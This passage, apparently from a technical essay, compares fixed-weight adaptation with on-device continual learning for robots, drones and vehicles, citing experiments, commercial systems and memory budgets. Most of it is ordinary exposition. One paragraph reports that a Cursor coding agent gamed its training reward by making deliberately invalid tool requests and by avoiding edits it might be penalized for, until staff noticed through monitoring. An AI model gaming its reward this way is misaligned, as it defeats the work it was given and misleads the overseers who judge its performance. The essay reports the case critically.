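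In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that a real robot doesn't have, covering friction, the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, and the height of the ground. A small network compresses these into eight numbers, which the walking policy receives along with the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together over 1.2 billion simulated steps, so the eight numbers come to encode how the robot should adjust its walk, without necessarily separating every physical cause.

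In the second stage, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. It can do this because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on carpet. The simulator can compute the true eight numbers at every moment, and these serve as training labels. While collecting this data, Kumar and colleagues ran the policy on the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, so the module trained on stumbles as well as smooth walking.

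On the real robot, the module produces a new estimate ten times a second and the policy issues commands a hundred times a second, both with fixed weights. In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the module and 52.1% without it. A policy that received the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%, so the module recovered nearly all the useful information from half a second of history. When the real robot stepped onto an oily sheet with plastic over its feet, the module's output shifted as the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the surface was slippery. The robot got across in 90% of attempts.

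Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) use the same principle in *RAPTOR* to fly many different drones with one network. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate policy for each, and then trained a single network to imitate all 1,000 policies without any information about which drone it was flying. The network has only 2,084 weights, but it carries a small internal state from one moment to the next. It flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms.

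A simple linear formula can calculate a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's internal state, although nobody trained the network to estimate it. The network's generality makes it somewhat less precise. On one small drone, its tracking error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy that other researchers had trained specifically for that drone model.

Legged robots differ from one another more than quadrotors do, and half a second of history is too little to tell them apart. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, extended the memory to as much as 18 seconds and trained a network on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. During training the memory carried over between attempts, so a fall in one could inform the next.

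In simulation, they tested the policy on ten robots it had never controlled, scoring how far each got towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained separately for each robot averaged 0.99. The practice helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, raising its score from 0.87 to 0.96. A network with an older type of memory, trained the same way, averaged only 0.37.

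On real robots, the policy switched to walking on three legs when the researchers locked one knee, and it switched from rolling to walking when they locked the wheels. A robot that falls and then does better on its next attempt has learned something in the everyday sense, but it keeps the lesson only while the fall remains in its memory.

General models for robot arms, such as the vision-language-action model that AgiBot's robots shared, are starting to adapt this way too. The model in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) takes in a window of its own recent observations and actions. Because a robot's next movement usually resembles its last one, the model can score well in training just by copying its last action. Copying fails when the recent past is unusual, which is when adaptation matters most. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) also feed their model its past rewards, and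 report that success rises during deployment while the weights stay fixed.

A robot can also look up what other robots did. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, gave a fixed model a library of expert demonstrations. At each step, the system gives the model the four stored moments that most resemble the current camera view. Over 25 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 40% of the time with these moments and 26% with four random ones, though the gain varied widely between tasks.

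The lookup was less accurate on the model's own runs, where the robot needed it most. For camera views from an expert's run, 87% of the retrieved moments came from the right task. The share fell to 52% for views from the model's own runs, which tend to wander from the expert's path. Some moments from the wrong task still helped, because picking up a soup can is much like picking up a milk carton. Others came from tasks with the same objects but a different goal, such as putting a bowl in a drawer instead of on top of the cabinet.

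### Steering a frozen model from outside

A model trained on one robot arm often does worse on another, for example one with softer control, delayed commands or a weak wrist. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (Han and Niranjani, 2026) corrects for this without changing the model or relying on its memory. The paper uses π0, a 3-billion-weight vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence.

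π0 plans 50 actions at a time, each of seven numbers, so a plan is a list of 350 numbers. It starts from random noise and turns the noise into a sensible plan in ten small steps. The robot carries out the first five actions, and then π0 plans again. Han and Niranjani add a nudge at each of the ten steps.

To find the direction of the nudge, they run the frozen model on both arms, keep the plans that succeeded, and train a small classifier to tell which arm each plan came from. The gradient of the classifier's score shows how to change the 350 numbers so that the plan looks more like a success on the new arm. Unlike the gradients used to train π0, this one changes only the plan and leaves the model's weights fixed. A cap limits each nudge to 20% of π0's own step, so π0 still determines which object the arm reaches for and where it puts it.

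They tested this in simulation, on tasks that π0 had learned with its original arm but that the classifier had never seen. With modified controllers, the average success rate rose from 72% to 80%. Success improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of controller and task set, and five of those improvements were statistically significant.

Results on damaged or different arms were mixed. Guidance raised the success rate of one arm with a weak wrist from 70% to 85% and lowered another's from 41% to 25%. With a locked wrist, success fell from 68.5% to 36% because the guided plans required a rotation the joint could not make. Han and Niranjani could not tell in advance which arms would benefit. When they knew the fault, a simple rule could do better. For a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds, sending each action four steps early brought success to 97.5%.

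On one arm with a weak wrist, guidance worked better than changing the weights. Fine-tuning π0 with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, lowered success from 42% to 29.5% with about as many trial runs as guidance used. Guidance raised it to 52.5%, and to 70.7% after the classifier was retrained on successes from guided runs. LoRA was tested with only one set of training settings, so a better-tuned version might close the gap. Still, a few dozen attempts are not much data for adjusting a 3-billion-weight model, and guidance is easy to switch off if it makes performance worse.

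The robot model never changes, but the method still involves some learning. Someone has to collect successful runs on each new arm and train a classifier on them.

### Where fixed-weight adaptation stops

Each of these methods can adapt only to conditions that its designer or its training provided for. openpilot can estimate the numbers in its car model, Neural-Fly can mix its learned features, Rapid Motor Adaptation can recognise the kinds of terrain and load that its simulator varied, and classifier guidance can push π0 towards plans that π0 could already produce. Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover the situations the robot will meet.

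A policy can also work somewhat outside that range. The A1 robot carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with at most six. LocoFormer coped with a locked knee, which its training never included. Eschmann and colleagues replaced up to three of a drone's propellers with a different type, and their policy still flew it, although every simulated drone had four identical ones. In each case, responses the policy already had were close enough to work.

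Performance declines farther outside the training range, sometimes gradually. RAPTOR was trained on simulated drones with thrust-to-weight ratios of at most 5. On a simulated racing drone with a ratio of about 12, the policy stayed in control but made large altitude errors. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the same drone's thrust to a ratio of 5, tracking became excellent.

A drone that adapts only by adjusting the coefficients of its features can cancel only forces that are some mixture of those features. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) also adjusts the shape of the features in flight. This widens the set of forces the drone can cancel, but the designer still chooses the family of shapes.

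Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, tested a quadrotor within and beyond the limits of what it could adapt to with a fixed network. Its policy infers the current wind from recent motion. When a familiar wind returned, the drone recovered in about one second with its weights fixed, while a system that refitted its model to each new wind took about five. They then cut one of the propellers, damage the policy had never encountered, and the tracking error was 52 centimetres. Two rounds of retraining on data from the damaged drone reduced the error to 24 centimetres, and it eventually fell to 12.

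## What is left that only learning on the spot can do?

The drone with the cut propeller could not fly accurately again until its network changed. Some reinforcement learning researchers think most deployed machines face a slower version of this problem, because the world gradually stops matching what they learned in training. They argue that these machines should keep learning for as long as they work. Behdin and colleagues made the fullest recent argument for this view at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

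### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues call the usual practice "train-then-fix", and it has had famous successes. AlphaGo had stopped learning by the time it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and frozen policies have steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in a fusion reactor. Behdin and colleagues attribute these successes to environments that didn't change or were easy to simulate, or to deployments too short for conditions to change much.

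Their own claim covers what they call measurable deployment, where the agent can't find a policy that is best in every situation but still receives a reward after deployment. This can be because its network can't represent such a policy, or because it lacks the time, data or computing power to find one. A reward carries less information than a label. For example, a one-star rating from a passenger shows that something went wrong with the trip, but not which turn the car should have taken.

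Four kinds of change keep the agent from ever finishing its learning. Its own actions can change the world, as when a video service that keeps recommending one kind of clip shifts its viewers' tastes. The world can change on its own, through seasons, worn parts or new market conditions. The people in charge can change the goal, for example by tightening a safety limit. And the agent can meet situations its training never covered, including rare disasters it had wrongly treated as impossible.

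The argument about new situations rests on the Big World Hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is vastly smaller than its environment. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and he and Javed have since started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton says no simulation will get everything right, for example the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors.

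A small agent can gain from constant adjustment even if the world never changes. Suppose a car stores a single number for how well its tyres grip. Half of its route is dry, with a grip of 0.8, and half is wet, with a grip of 0.4. The best fixed number is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.2 everywhere. A car that keeps re-estimating the number is nearly right everywhere except just after the surface changes. Researchers call this tracking. The agent fits the part of the world it is in because it can't store a model of all of it.

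*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a bigger computer can't remove the problem, because an agent is part of its environment and the environment always has more capacity than anything inside it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying picture of reality. If so, an agent trained that way should work in the real world without learning anything more.

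The Big World Hypothesis is surely right about today's robots, but it doesn't specify how much a robot loses by being small. The car in the example needs only a second stored number and a rain sensor to stop tracking. Behdin and colleagues accept that a checkers program with a provably perfect strategy has nothing left to learn. A warehouse robot has no such strategy, but what it misses may still reduce its performance very little.

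### Can a fixed network count as learning?

Behdin and colleagues take their definition of the problem from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Informally, a problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. The formal version treats an agent as any rule λ that turns the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, into its next action. The designer also picks a set of simpler agents, called the basis. For a robot, the basis might be all the possible weight settings of one network. Learning then means switching between members of the basis as experience comes in. An agent stops learning if, after some history h, there is a member λ_B of the basis for which

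λ(h, h′) = λ_B(h, h′) for every continuation h′ that can occur

The agent behaves like one fixed member of the basis from then on. The problem is continual if none of the best agents ever settles on one member in this way.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent that moves around a grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. The layout has a 0.1% chance of changing at each step, and the agent can't see which one it is in. One learner kept a constant learning rate of 0.1, while another gradually reduced its rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant rate earned more, which they call unsurprising. The other learner eventually couldn't adjust to a new layout, much like a steering estimator whose gain has shrunk to almost nothing by the time the car hits a kerb.

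They also prove that, apart from one special case, a designer can always choose a different basis under which the same problem is no longer continual. The A1 walking robot, whose weights are frozen, is an example. If the basis contains only walks that each suit one kind of ground, the robot switches between them for as long as the ground varies, so by this definition it never stops learning. If the basis contains whole networks, including the module that reads the last half-second of movement, the robot remains a single member of the basis throughout.

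Abel and colleagues answer that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what a designer can build. That is fair, but the best machine may need to adapt for ever without its weights changing. A robot maker still has to find out whether some fixed network, small enough for the on-board computer, adapts well enough, and the definition doesn't settle that. Behdin and colleagues allow in a footnote that an agent could count as settled if it stays close to some fixed policy, since real jobs have an acceptable range of performance.

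### The rusting pendulum

To show what freezing a policy can cost, Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose hinge rusts. The agent has to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there. At each step it observes the rod's position and speed of rotation, and picks one of seven levels of torque. Its reward is

r = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 A²)

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ is the speed of rotation and A is the torque. The best possible reward is therefore zero, for a rod that stands still without effort. Rust adds a drag of −b θ̇, and the coefficient b grows roughly with the square of the time, plus some random noise.

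One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, with no resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse because they had learned at low friction and never learned the larger torques needed later. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Behdin and colleagues show the result as curves without stating average scores, and add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

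The experiment leaves out the methods of the previous section. Rust is one unknown number in an equation whose form the designer knows. Over a step of length Δt,

change in θ̇ = (gravity term + torque term − b θ̇) × Δt

Everything here except b is known or measurable, so recursive least squares could estimate b while the pendulum swings, just as it estimates a car's steering offset. The controller could then add torque to cancel the drag. For a rod of mass m and length l, the torque term is 3A ÷ (m l²), so the extra torque needed is b θ̇ m l² ÷ 3. This works until the motor reaches its limit. The experiment includes neither a frozen policy with such an estimator nor a periodically retrained policy. It shows that a policy that cannot adapt fails when friction rises, which few people would dispute.

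Behdin and colleagues themselves call the pendulum a toy problem. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that artificial tests of continual learning have unnatural shifts and don't capture the situation of a small agent in a big world.

### Two successes on servers

Commercial systems provide better evidence. Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

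0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying quiet unless it expects at least a 25% chance. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, which is why Cursor has to release new versions so often. The model that came out of this process made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

Lyft's system learns what a driver's position is worth. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 before logging off and the other $150, so the value of being there at that time is $225. Every few seconds, the system matches riders with drivers and then corrects its values. Leaving out the discount for time, the correction is

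new value here = old value here + learning rate × (fare + value at destination − old value here)

If a driver takes a $45 trip to a place worth $200, and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of Oakland at 7 am rises from $225 to $227. Earlier systems of this kind learned from stored data and then kept their values fixed for perhaps a week. Lyft's system could track a shortage of drivers in Miami on New Year's Eve as it happened.

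Lyft switched between the old and new methods for a month, in blocks of more than four hours because the market took two or three hours to settle after each switch. Requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%, and the company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The old method didn't consider future earnings at all, so the gain combines the benefit of estimating them with the benefit of updating the estimates in real time. Cursor's comparison with its previous model has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show how a newly trained model would have done if Cursor had then frozen it.

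Both systems learn on servers, so their success is evidence for online learning but not for on-device learning. It may even be evidence against on-device learning. In the Sequoia interview, Javed says Cursor avoids damaging what its model already knows by averaging over a large batch of data from many users. Most machines have only a single stream of experience, and he says naive updates from one stream destroy earlier knowledge. He calls this an algorithmic gap, which Oak Lab hopes to close. A robot that learns alone on its own computer doesn't have the pooled data that both systems depend on.

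As their third case for learning after deployment, Behdin and colleagues point out that robot policies trained in simulation often fail on real machines because friction, cameras and delays differ. The failures show that these differences matter, but the drone policy trained on 1,000 simulated quadrotors flew ten real ones with its weights fixed, so some policies can cope with them.

### How the replies to critics hold up

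One objection Behdin and colleagues answer is that companies already adapt by retraining. They agree that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning, but object mainly that people decide when it happens and what the model learns. Their reply is good for places that people understand poorly, such as other planets. But a server could also decide for itself when to retrain, so the reply has no bearing on where the learning runs.

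Sutton and Javed faced a version of the same objection when their interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed replied by asking how many engineers it took to build and repeatedly correct the simulator. His argument is about cost, so it is weaker for a company that can spread the engineers' pay across thousands of identical cars than for the owner of a single unusual robot.

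Behdin and colleagues reject the objection that well-trained policies generalise far enough. They argue that pretraining helps at the start but can't take a machine beyond the conditions it covered. The cut propeller example supports them, though the walking robot that coped with a locked knee shows that this limit isn't sharp. This leaves open whether a model's memory of recent events could replace weight changes.

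Their reply about jobs that seem never to change is weaker. They argue that an industrial arm repeating one movement still drifts because its joints wear. That is true, but calibration corrects this kind of slow drift.

They concede most on the reward, accepting that a machine has nothing to learn from without one. Factory instruments can score how well a robot vacuum cleaner performs, but in a home it gets only sporadic feedback, which a failing sensor can corrupt.

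Trustworthy signals are hard to get. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a later Cursor system that trains a coding agent on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. The training originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so the agent learned to avoid penalties by making invalid requests when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They also test each version before release. A robot that learns alone would have the same incentives to exploit its reward, without staff to notice and correct the problem.

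On safety, Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy either degrades dangerously or needs human intervention, which has risks of its own. Their argument leaves out a machine that recognises when it can't handle a situation, stops, and waits for a tested update. Whether learning machines are safer depends on how they fail, which we can't learn from the pendulum.

### A test for necessity

Behdin and colleagues suggest that operators ask whether a system still receives a reward, whether it gets worse without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. Three yeses mean that the operator gives up performance by freezing the system. They don't mean that it must learn on board, since a server might do the learning or a good estimator might make it unnecessary. Learning on board is necessary only if all of these hold:

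1. The change matters. The machine does its job much worse or more dangerously, and it can't simply stop and wait.
2. No outside loop can answer it. The change comes too fast, or the data can't leave the machine, or the change affects one machine only and nobody will maintain a separate version for it.
3. Fixed-weight adaptation doesn't cover it.
4. The machine can measure its own error on board, reliably enough to learn from.

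Speed is easy to misjudge. The time an outside loop needs is

noticing + sending + training + checking + installing

and moving the training on board removes only the sending and the installing. In Waymo's school bus case, those steps took less than a quarter of the time, and the staged installation was itself partly a check. An operator could save more time by dropping the checks, but it could do that in the cloud as well.

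Retraining in the cloud can also work when a change affects only one machine. AdaptAV, for example, retrained a single vehicle's detector on a server. Such a change is a reason to learn on board only when the link is poor or when a separate version for each machine costs too much to test and maintain.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together. A machine can measure its own motion well, but that is where fixed-weight adaptation works best. It is poor at measuring what a new sign means or whether a bus is loading children, so it has no error to learn from in those cases. Few changes meet both conditions, as the seven cases below show.

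| Case | Outside loop | Fixed-weight adaptation | Error signal on board | Must it learn on board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | A day or more | Covers position and most slip | Usually | Not so far |
| Robotaxi in a new city | Finishes before launch | Maps cover much of it | Weak | No |
| City-wide signal failure | More than 16 days | A rule and a message cover it | Misleading | No |
| Submerged vehicle | Days, or until it surfaces | Covers currents and sensor errors | Good for motion only | Rarely |
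| Jammed drone | None while jammed | Covers it if designers planned for it | Mostly lost | Rarely |
| Household robot | Data must stay in the home | Covers the map, not new skills | Occasional corrections | In the home, for new skills |
| Robot with a damaged leg | None if nobody can reach it | Covers some damage | Good | Yes, for damage beyond its training |

### The Mars rover

Mars seems the obvious place for a machine that learns alone. Universe Magazine's *Perseverance rover has been “taught” to navigate without guidance from Earth* puts the planet about 225 million kilometres away, so a signal takes about 25 minutes to get there and back. After each drive, NASA's Perseverance rover had to wait a day or more for its exact position while experts on Earth matched its panorama with pictures from orbit. On long drives, its own estimate could be wrong by up to 35 metres, and it sometimes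 stopped early in case a hazard was nearby.

Since February 2026, the rover has been able to match the pictures itself, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover. It takes about two minutes and finds its position to within 25 centimetres. Nothing on the rover learns in the process. Engineers wrote the matching algorithm on Earth and tested it on data from 264 earlier stops. The rover runs it more than once and accepts a position only if the results agree.

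Perseverance drives itself for more than 90% of its distance, but people still handle unfamiliar situations. On a climb out of Jezero Crater, the ground was much looser than it looked. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners on Earth raised the limits on wheel slip, picked a rockier route, and had the rover drive sideways and backwards. At another site, slip passed 94% and the scientists abandoned it. A rover that learned on board how the ground behaved might have coped sooner. But near the top of the climb, a 75-metre stretch was so featureless that the rover's camera tracking failed 34 times. The rover uses that tracking to measure slip, so a learning rover would have lost the error signal it needed there.

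Wear has been slow enough for engineers on Earth to deal with. Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues (2018) date the unexpected damage to the wheels of an older rover, Curiosity, from October 2013. Their remedy is software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the terrain under it. JPL tested it for 18 months, uploaded it in March 2017 and approved it for use that June, according to the laboratory's *An Algorithm Helps Protect Mars Curiosity's Wheels* (2017). The rover was still driving when the fix was approved, more than three and a half years after the first damage.

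### Robotaxis and dark traffic lights

A robotaxi company chooses when to open in a new city, so the cloud loop has months to work. The company can map the streets, drive them with staff on board and retrain before it carries a passenger. A network can perform worse on new streets, but retraining on a server can fix this, as it did for AdaptAV's small detector.

In the San Francisco power cut, the cars already knew the rule for dark traffic lights, and some got stuck only because they asked remote workers to confirm it. The outage looks like a better candidate for learning on board because it was over long before Waymo's update reached the cars, and a car could in principle learn to stop asking. If workers had answered yes 20 times in a row, a standard rule of thumb would put the chance of another yes at 21 in 22. But a central server could keep that count for the whole fleet without changing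 any network's weights. A car that acted on the count would also be dropping a safety check during an emergency, based on a single evening's evidence. Waymo's own remedy is to tell the cars about regional outages, which takes one short message.

### Out of contact

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A message takes nearly seven seconds to cover 10 kilometres, but the low data rate is a bigger limit. At 5 kilobits per second, a plausible rate over such distances, the 300-megabyte clip that a car can send in under half a minute would take five and a half days. Even a 28-megabyte detector would take 12 hours to arrive.

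Survey vehicles today mostly follow a planned route. They use sonar to measure their speed over the seabed, correct for currents, and surface when something goes wrong. Surfacing gives them a satellite position and a radio link, so the first condition usually isn't met. A vehicle under ice can't surface, but an estimator can handle its likely problems, such as a current or a biased sensor. If its sonar picked up an unfamiliar object, the vehicle would have no one to label the object.

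Jamming cuts a drone off more abruptly. It blocks the control link and often satellite positioning too, so no outside loop exists while the jamming lasts. But designers can anticipate it. Ordinary drones hover, land or try to fly home when they lose the link, and some can navigate by matching camera images to a stored map, much as Perseverance does. To learn to navigate better, a drone would need to compare its estimated position with its true one, and jamming removes the best source of the true position. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it is 50 metres off after 5 kilometres, and the drone can't tell in which direction.

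### The home and the broken leg

A household robot whose recordings may not leave the house can't learn from them in the cloud. Much of what it needs is memory. Robot vacuum cleaners already build a map of the rooms and use it without changing their networks. But to learn a new skill, such as folding an awkward garment unlike anything in its training, the robot needs new weights or a very good memory. Its only error signal may be the few corrections its owner has the patience to give, and fine-tuning on so few examples can make a robot worse, as it did with π0. A computer elsewhere in the house could train the network overnight, so privacy doesn't require training on the robot itself.

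The strongest case for learning on the spot is the robot with a damaged leg. Suppose it is inspecting a collapsed tunnel, where nobody can repair it and no signal gets out. Its gyroscopes and joint sensors show at once whether its body is moving as intended, so it needs no labels. Learning is too slow to prevent the first fall, though. A body 30 centimetres off the ground falls in about a quarter of a second, and the A1 robot's adaptation module would produce only two or three estimates in that time. The robot has to handle the stumble with fixed weights, which sometimes also produce a new way to walk, as with the locked knee. If they don't, the robot can try different movements, measure the results and update its policy on the spot.

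A commercial robot with a failed joint normally sits down and waits for a technician. In the tunnel no technician is coming, so the robot can walk out only if its own computer can train a network on data from a few minutes of limping.

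## Can the computer inside a vehicle learn, from many examples or from one?

Onboard computers in vehicles and robots can train a small network, or just the last layer of a larger one, in milliseconds per update. Training a large network in full needs many times the memory of inference and takes computing time from the software that keeps the machine safe.

### What a training step has to store

In the fuel-economy example, the gradient for the weight depended on how wrong the predictions were and how heavy each car was. Similarly, in a large network, the gradient for a weight is an error signal multiplied by the weight's input, which for most weights is the output of the previous layer. Training therefore has to keep every layer's output for the backward pass, while inference can discard it.

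The backward pass also needs more arithmetic. For most layers, it calculates both how to change the weights and what error signal to pass to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as long as inference. Bhatnagar, Paule and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Adaptive Battery Power Prediction for Electric Vehicles*, measured a ratio of three to six on two small processors.

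Training also needs more precise numbers. Many inference chips use 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. If these are spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of 0.5 should change a weight by 0.0005, which rounds to zero. Training therefore normally uses 32-bit numbers, which take four times the memory.

### The memory for one small network

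Suppose a network sorts 96-by-96-pixel colour photos into ten kinds of road sign. Four layers of 3-by-3 filters each halve the image's width and height, and a last layer turns 128 averages into ten scores.

| Layer | Values it outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 | none |
| 1 | 48 × 48 × 16 = 36,864 | 448 |
| 2 | 24 × 24 × 32 = 18,432 | 4,640 |
| 3 | 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 | 18,496 |
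| 4 | 6 × 6 × 128 = 4,608 | 73,856 |
| Last | 10 scores from 128 averages | 1,290 |

For inference, the 98,730 weights take 99 kilobytes at 8 bits each. The computer holds only one layer's input and output at a time. The largest pair, the image and the first layer's output, takes 65 kilobytes.

To train the whole network on 16 photos at once, the computer needs 32-bit weights and a gradient for each of them. It also keeps 96,906 values per photo, counting the image, the averages and the scores:

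96,906 × 4 bytes × 16 photos = 6.2 megabytes

To train only the last layer, the computer runs the other layers as ordinary 8-bit inference and doesn't keep their intermediate values. It stores the 128 averages for each photo, plus the last layer's weights and gradients, all as 32-bit numbers.

| Kilobytes | Inference | Training all layers | Training the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 99 | 395 | 103 |
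| Gradients | none | 395 | 5 |
| Intermediate values | 65 | 6,202 | 73 |
| Total | about 160 | about 7,000 | about 180 |

Training the whole network takes more than 40 times as much memory as inference, while training only the last layer takes about 10% more than inference. The computer could reduce the memory for full training to about 1.2 megabytes by processing the 16 photos one at a time and adding up their gradients, without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

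A car's main computer can easily spare seven megabytes, but that is far too much for the chips inside sensors. Pavan and colleagues point out that frozen weights can stay in flash memory, which the device writes once, while everything involved in learning has to share the working memory. The smallest chips in their survey have between 8 and 264 kilobytes of working memory. Training only the last layer of the sign network needs about 83 kilobytes, so it would fit on the larger of these chips.

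The stored averages take 512 bytes per photo, compared with 27,648 for the photo itself, so a machine can keep a thousand examples in half a megabyte and train on them repeatedly without running the frozen layers again.

### Training the last layer with an inference chip

Some robots and cameras already carry a chip built for inference only. In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026) connected one such chip, the 1.5-watt Hailo-8L, to a Raspberry Pi 5 to speed up training. The chip ran the frozen layers in 8-bit numbers, and the Pi's processor trained the last layer in 32-bit numbers. The table shows the resources used per training image and the final accuracy on a standard 100-category photo dataset, with and without the chip.

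| Network | Time, Pi alone | Time, with chip | Energy, Pi alone | Energy, with chip | Accuracy, Pi alone | Accuracy, with chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92.9 ms | 6.0 ms | 526 mJ | 39 mJ | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| EfficientNet-Lite 4 | 178.3 ms | 23.9 ms | 1,043 mJ | 125 mJ | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 57.3 ms | 13.7 ms | 287 mJ | 78 mJ | 68.3% | 55.5% |
| FastViT-SA12 | 223.9 ms | 22.8 ms | 1,225 mJ | 120 mJ | 71.2% | 50.2% |

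Training ResNet18 with five passes over the 50,000 photos would take 25 minutes and 2.7 watt-hours with the chip, and about six and a half hours and 37 watt-hours without it. The chip was also faster and used less energy than a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with a graphics processor, which took 13.7 milliseconds and 128 millijoules per image.

The other networks lost accuracy when their values were rounded to 8 bits. MobileNetV3 lost 13 percentage points and FastViT lost 21, because the rounding distorted the values that the last layer learned from. These were the best results after Piechocki and colleagues tried several ways to repair the distortion, using sample photos on a powerful workstation. On an easier set of cat and dog photos, the losses were about 2 and 8 points. A developer therefore has to test each network on the chip before relying on it. Piechocki and colleagues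 did not measure peak memory, and they supplied a correct label with every image, whereas a vehicle on the road rarely has such labels.

### A battery predictor that updates every second

Bhatnagar and colleagues' network predicts how much power an electric car will draw over the next one to three seconds, using data such as speed, throttle and heating. The car can use the prediction to manage its battery better. A moment later, it measures the actual draw, so no one has to supply the correct answer. The difference between the predicted and actual draw gives the loss for one gradient step. The learning rate is a tenth of the original, so that a single odd reading can't change the network much.

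The researchers used recordings of 72 trips in a BMW i3. They set aside one summer trip and one winter trip, trained the networks on the rest, and replayed the two trips on an evaluation board. The summer trip was very different from the training data, and the prediction error on it was 184% higher on average than on the ordinary test data. On the winter trip it was 46% higher.

They then let four networks update themselves during these trips. The sizes and times below are for the versions that predict one second ahead, and the last column averages over all prediction distances and both trips.

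| Network | Size of weights | One update, Arm processor at 1.2 GHz | One update, Rocket processor at 150 MHz | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNPTS | 0.007 MB | 0.4 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.26% |
| BiTCN | 0.034 MB | 1.2 ms | 21 ms | 2.33% |
| MLP | 8.1 MB | 79 ms | 1.6 s | 0.53% |
| TiDE | 20.4 MB | 199 ms | 4.1 s | 1.76% |

Computing power was mostly sufficient. The Arm processor could update every network within the second before the next reading, and the Rocket processor could do so for all but the two largest. Bhatnagar and colleagues estimate that training needs at least twice as much memory as the weights alone, or only about 40 megabytes for the largest network.

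The benefit was small, however. The best result was a 7.49% reduction in error, for BiTCN on the summer trip, and the same network got 1.24% worse when it predicted two seconds ahead. If the error has risen to 2.84 times its usual level, cutting it by 7.49% leaves it at 2.63 times. One gradient step per reading was too little to restore the accuracy lost when conditions changed.

The researchers also tried training after a trip, with 100 passes over the recorded data. This reduced the error by up to 14.88%, but they tested the networks on the same trip they had just trained on, so the result doesn't show whether predictions would improve on the next trip. They also compared the results only with a network that had no updates. A simple correction, such as adding the average of the last few errors to the next prediction, might have reduced the error as much without changing any weights.

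### Training and driving on the same processor

The networks that process camera images are larger than the tiny battery networks and already keep a vehicle's computer busy. Li (2026), in *Towards Deployable On-Device Machine Learning Systems*, ran six object detectors on three NVIDIA Jetson boards, which many robots use. The largest detector ran out of memory on the smallest board during inference alone.

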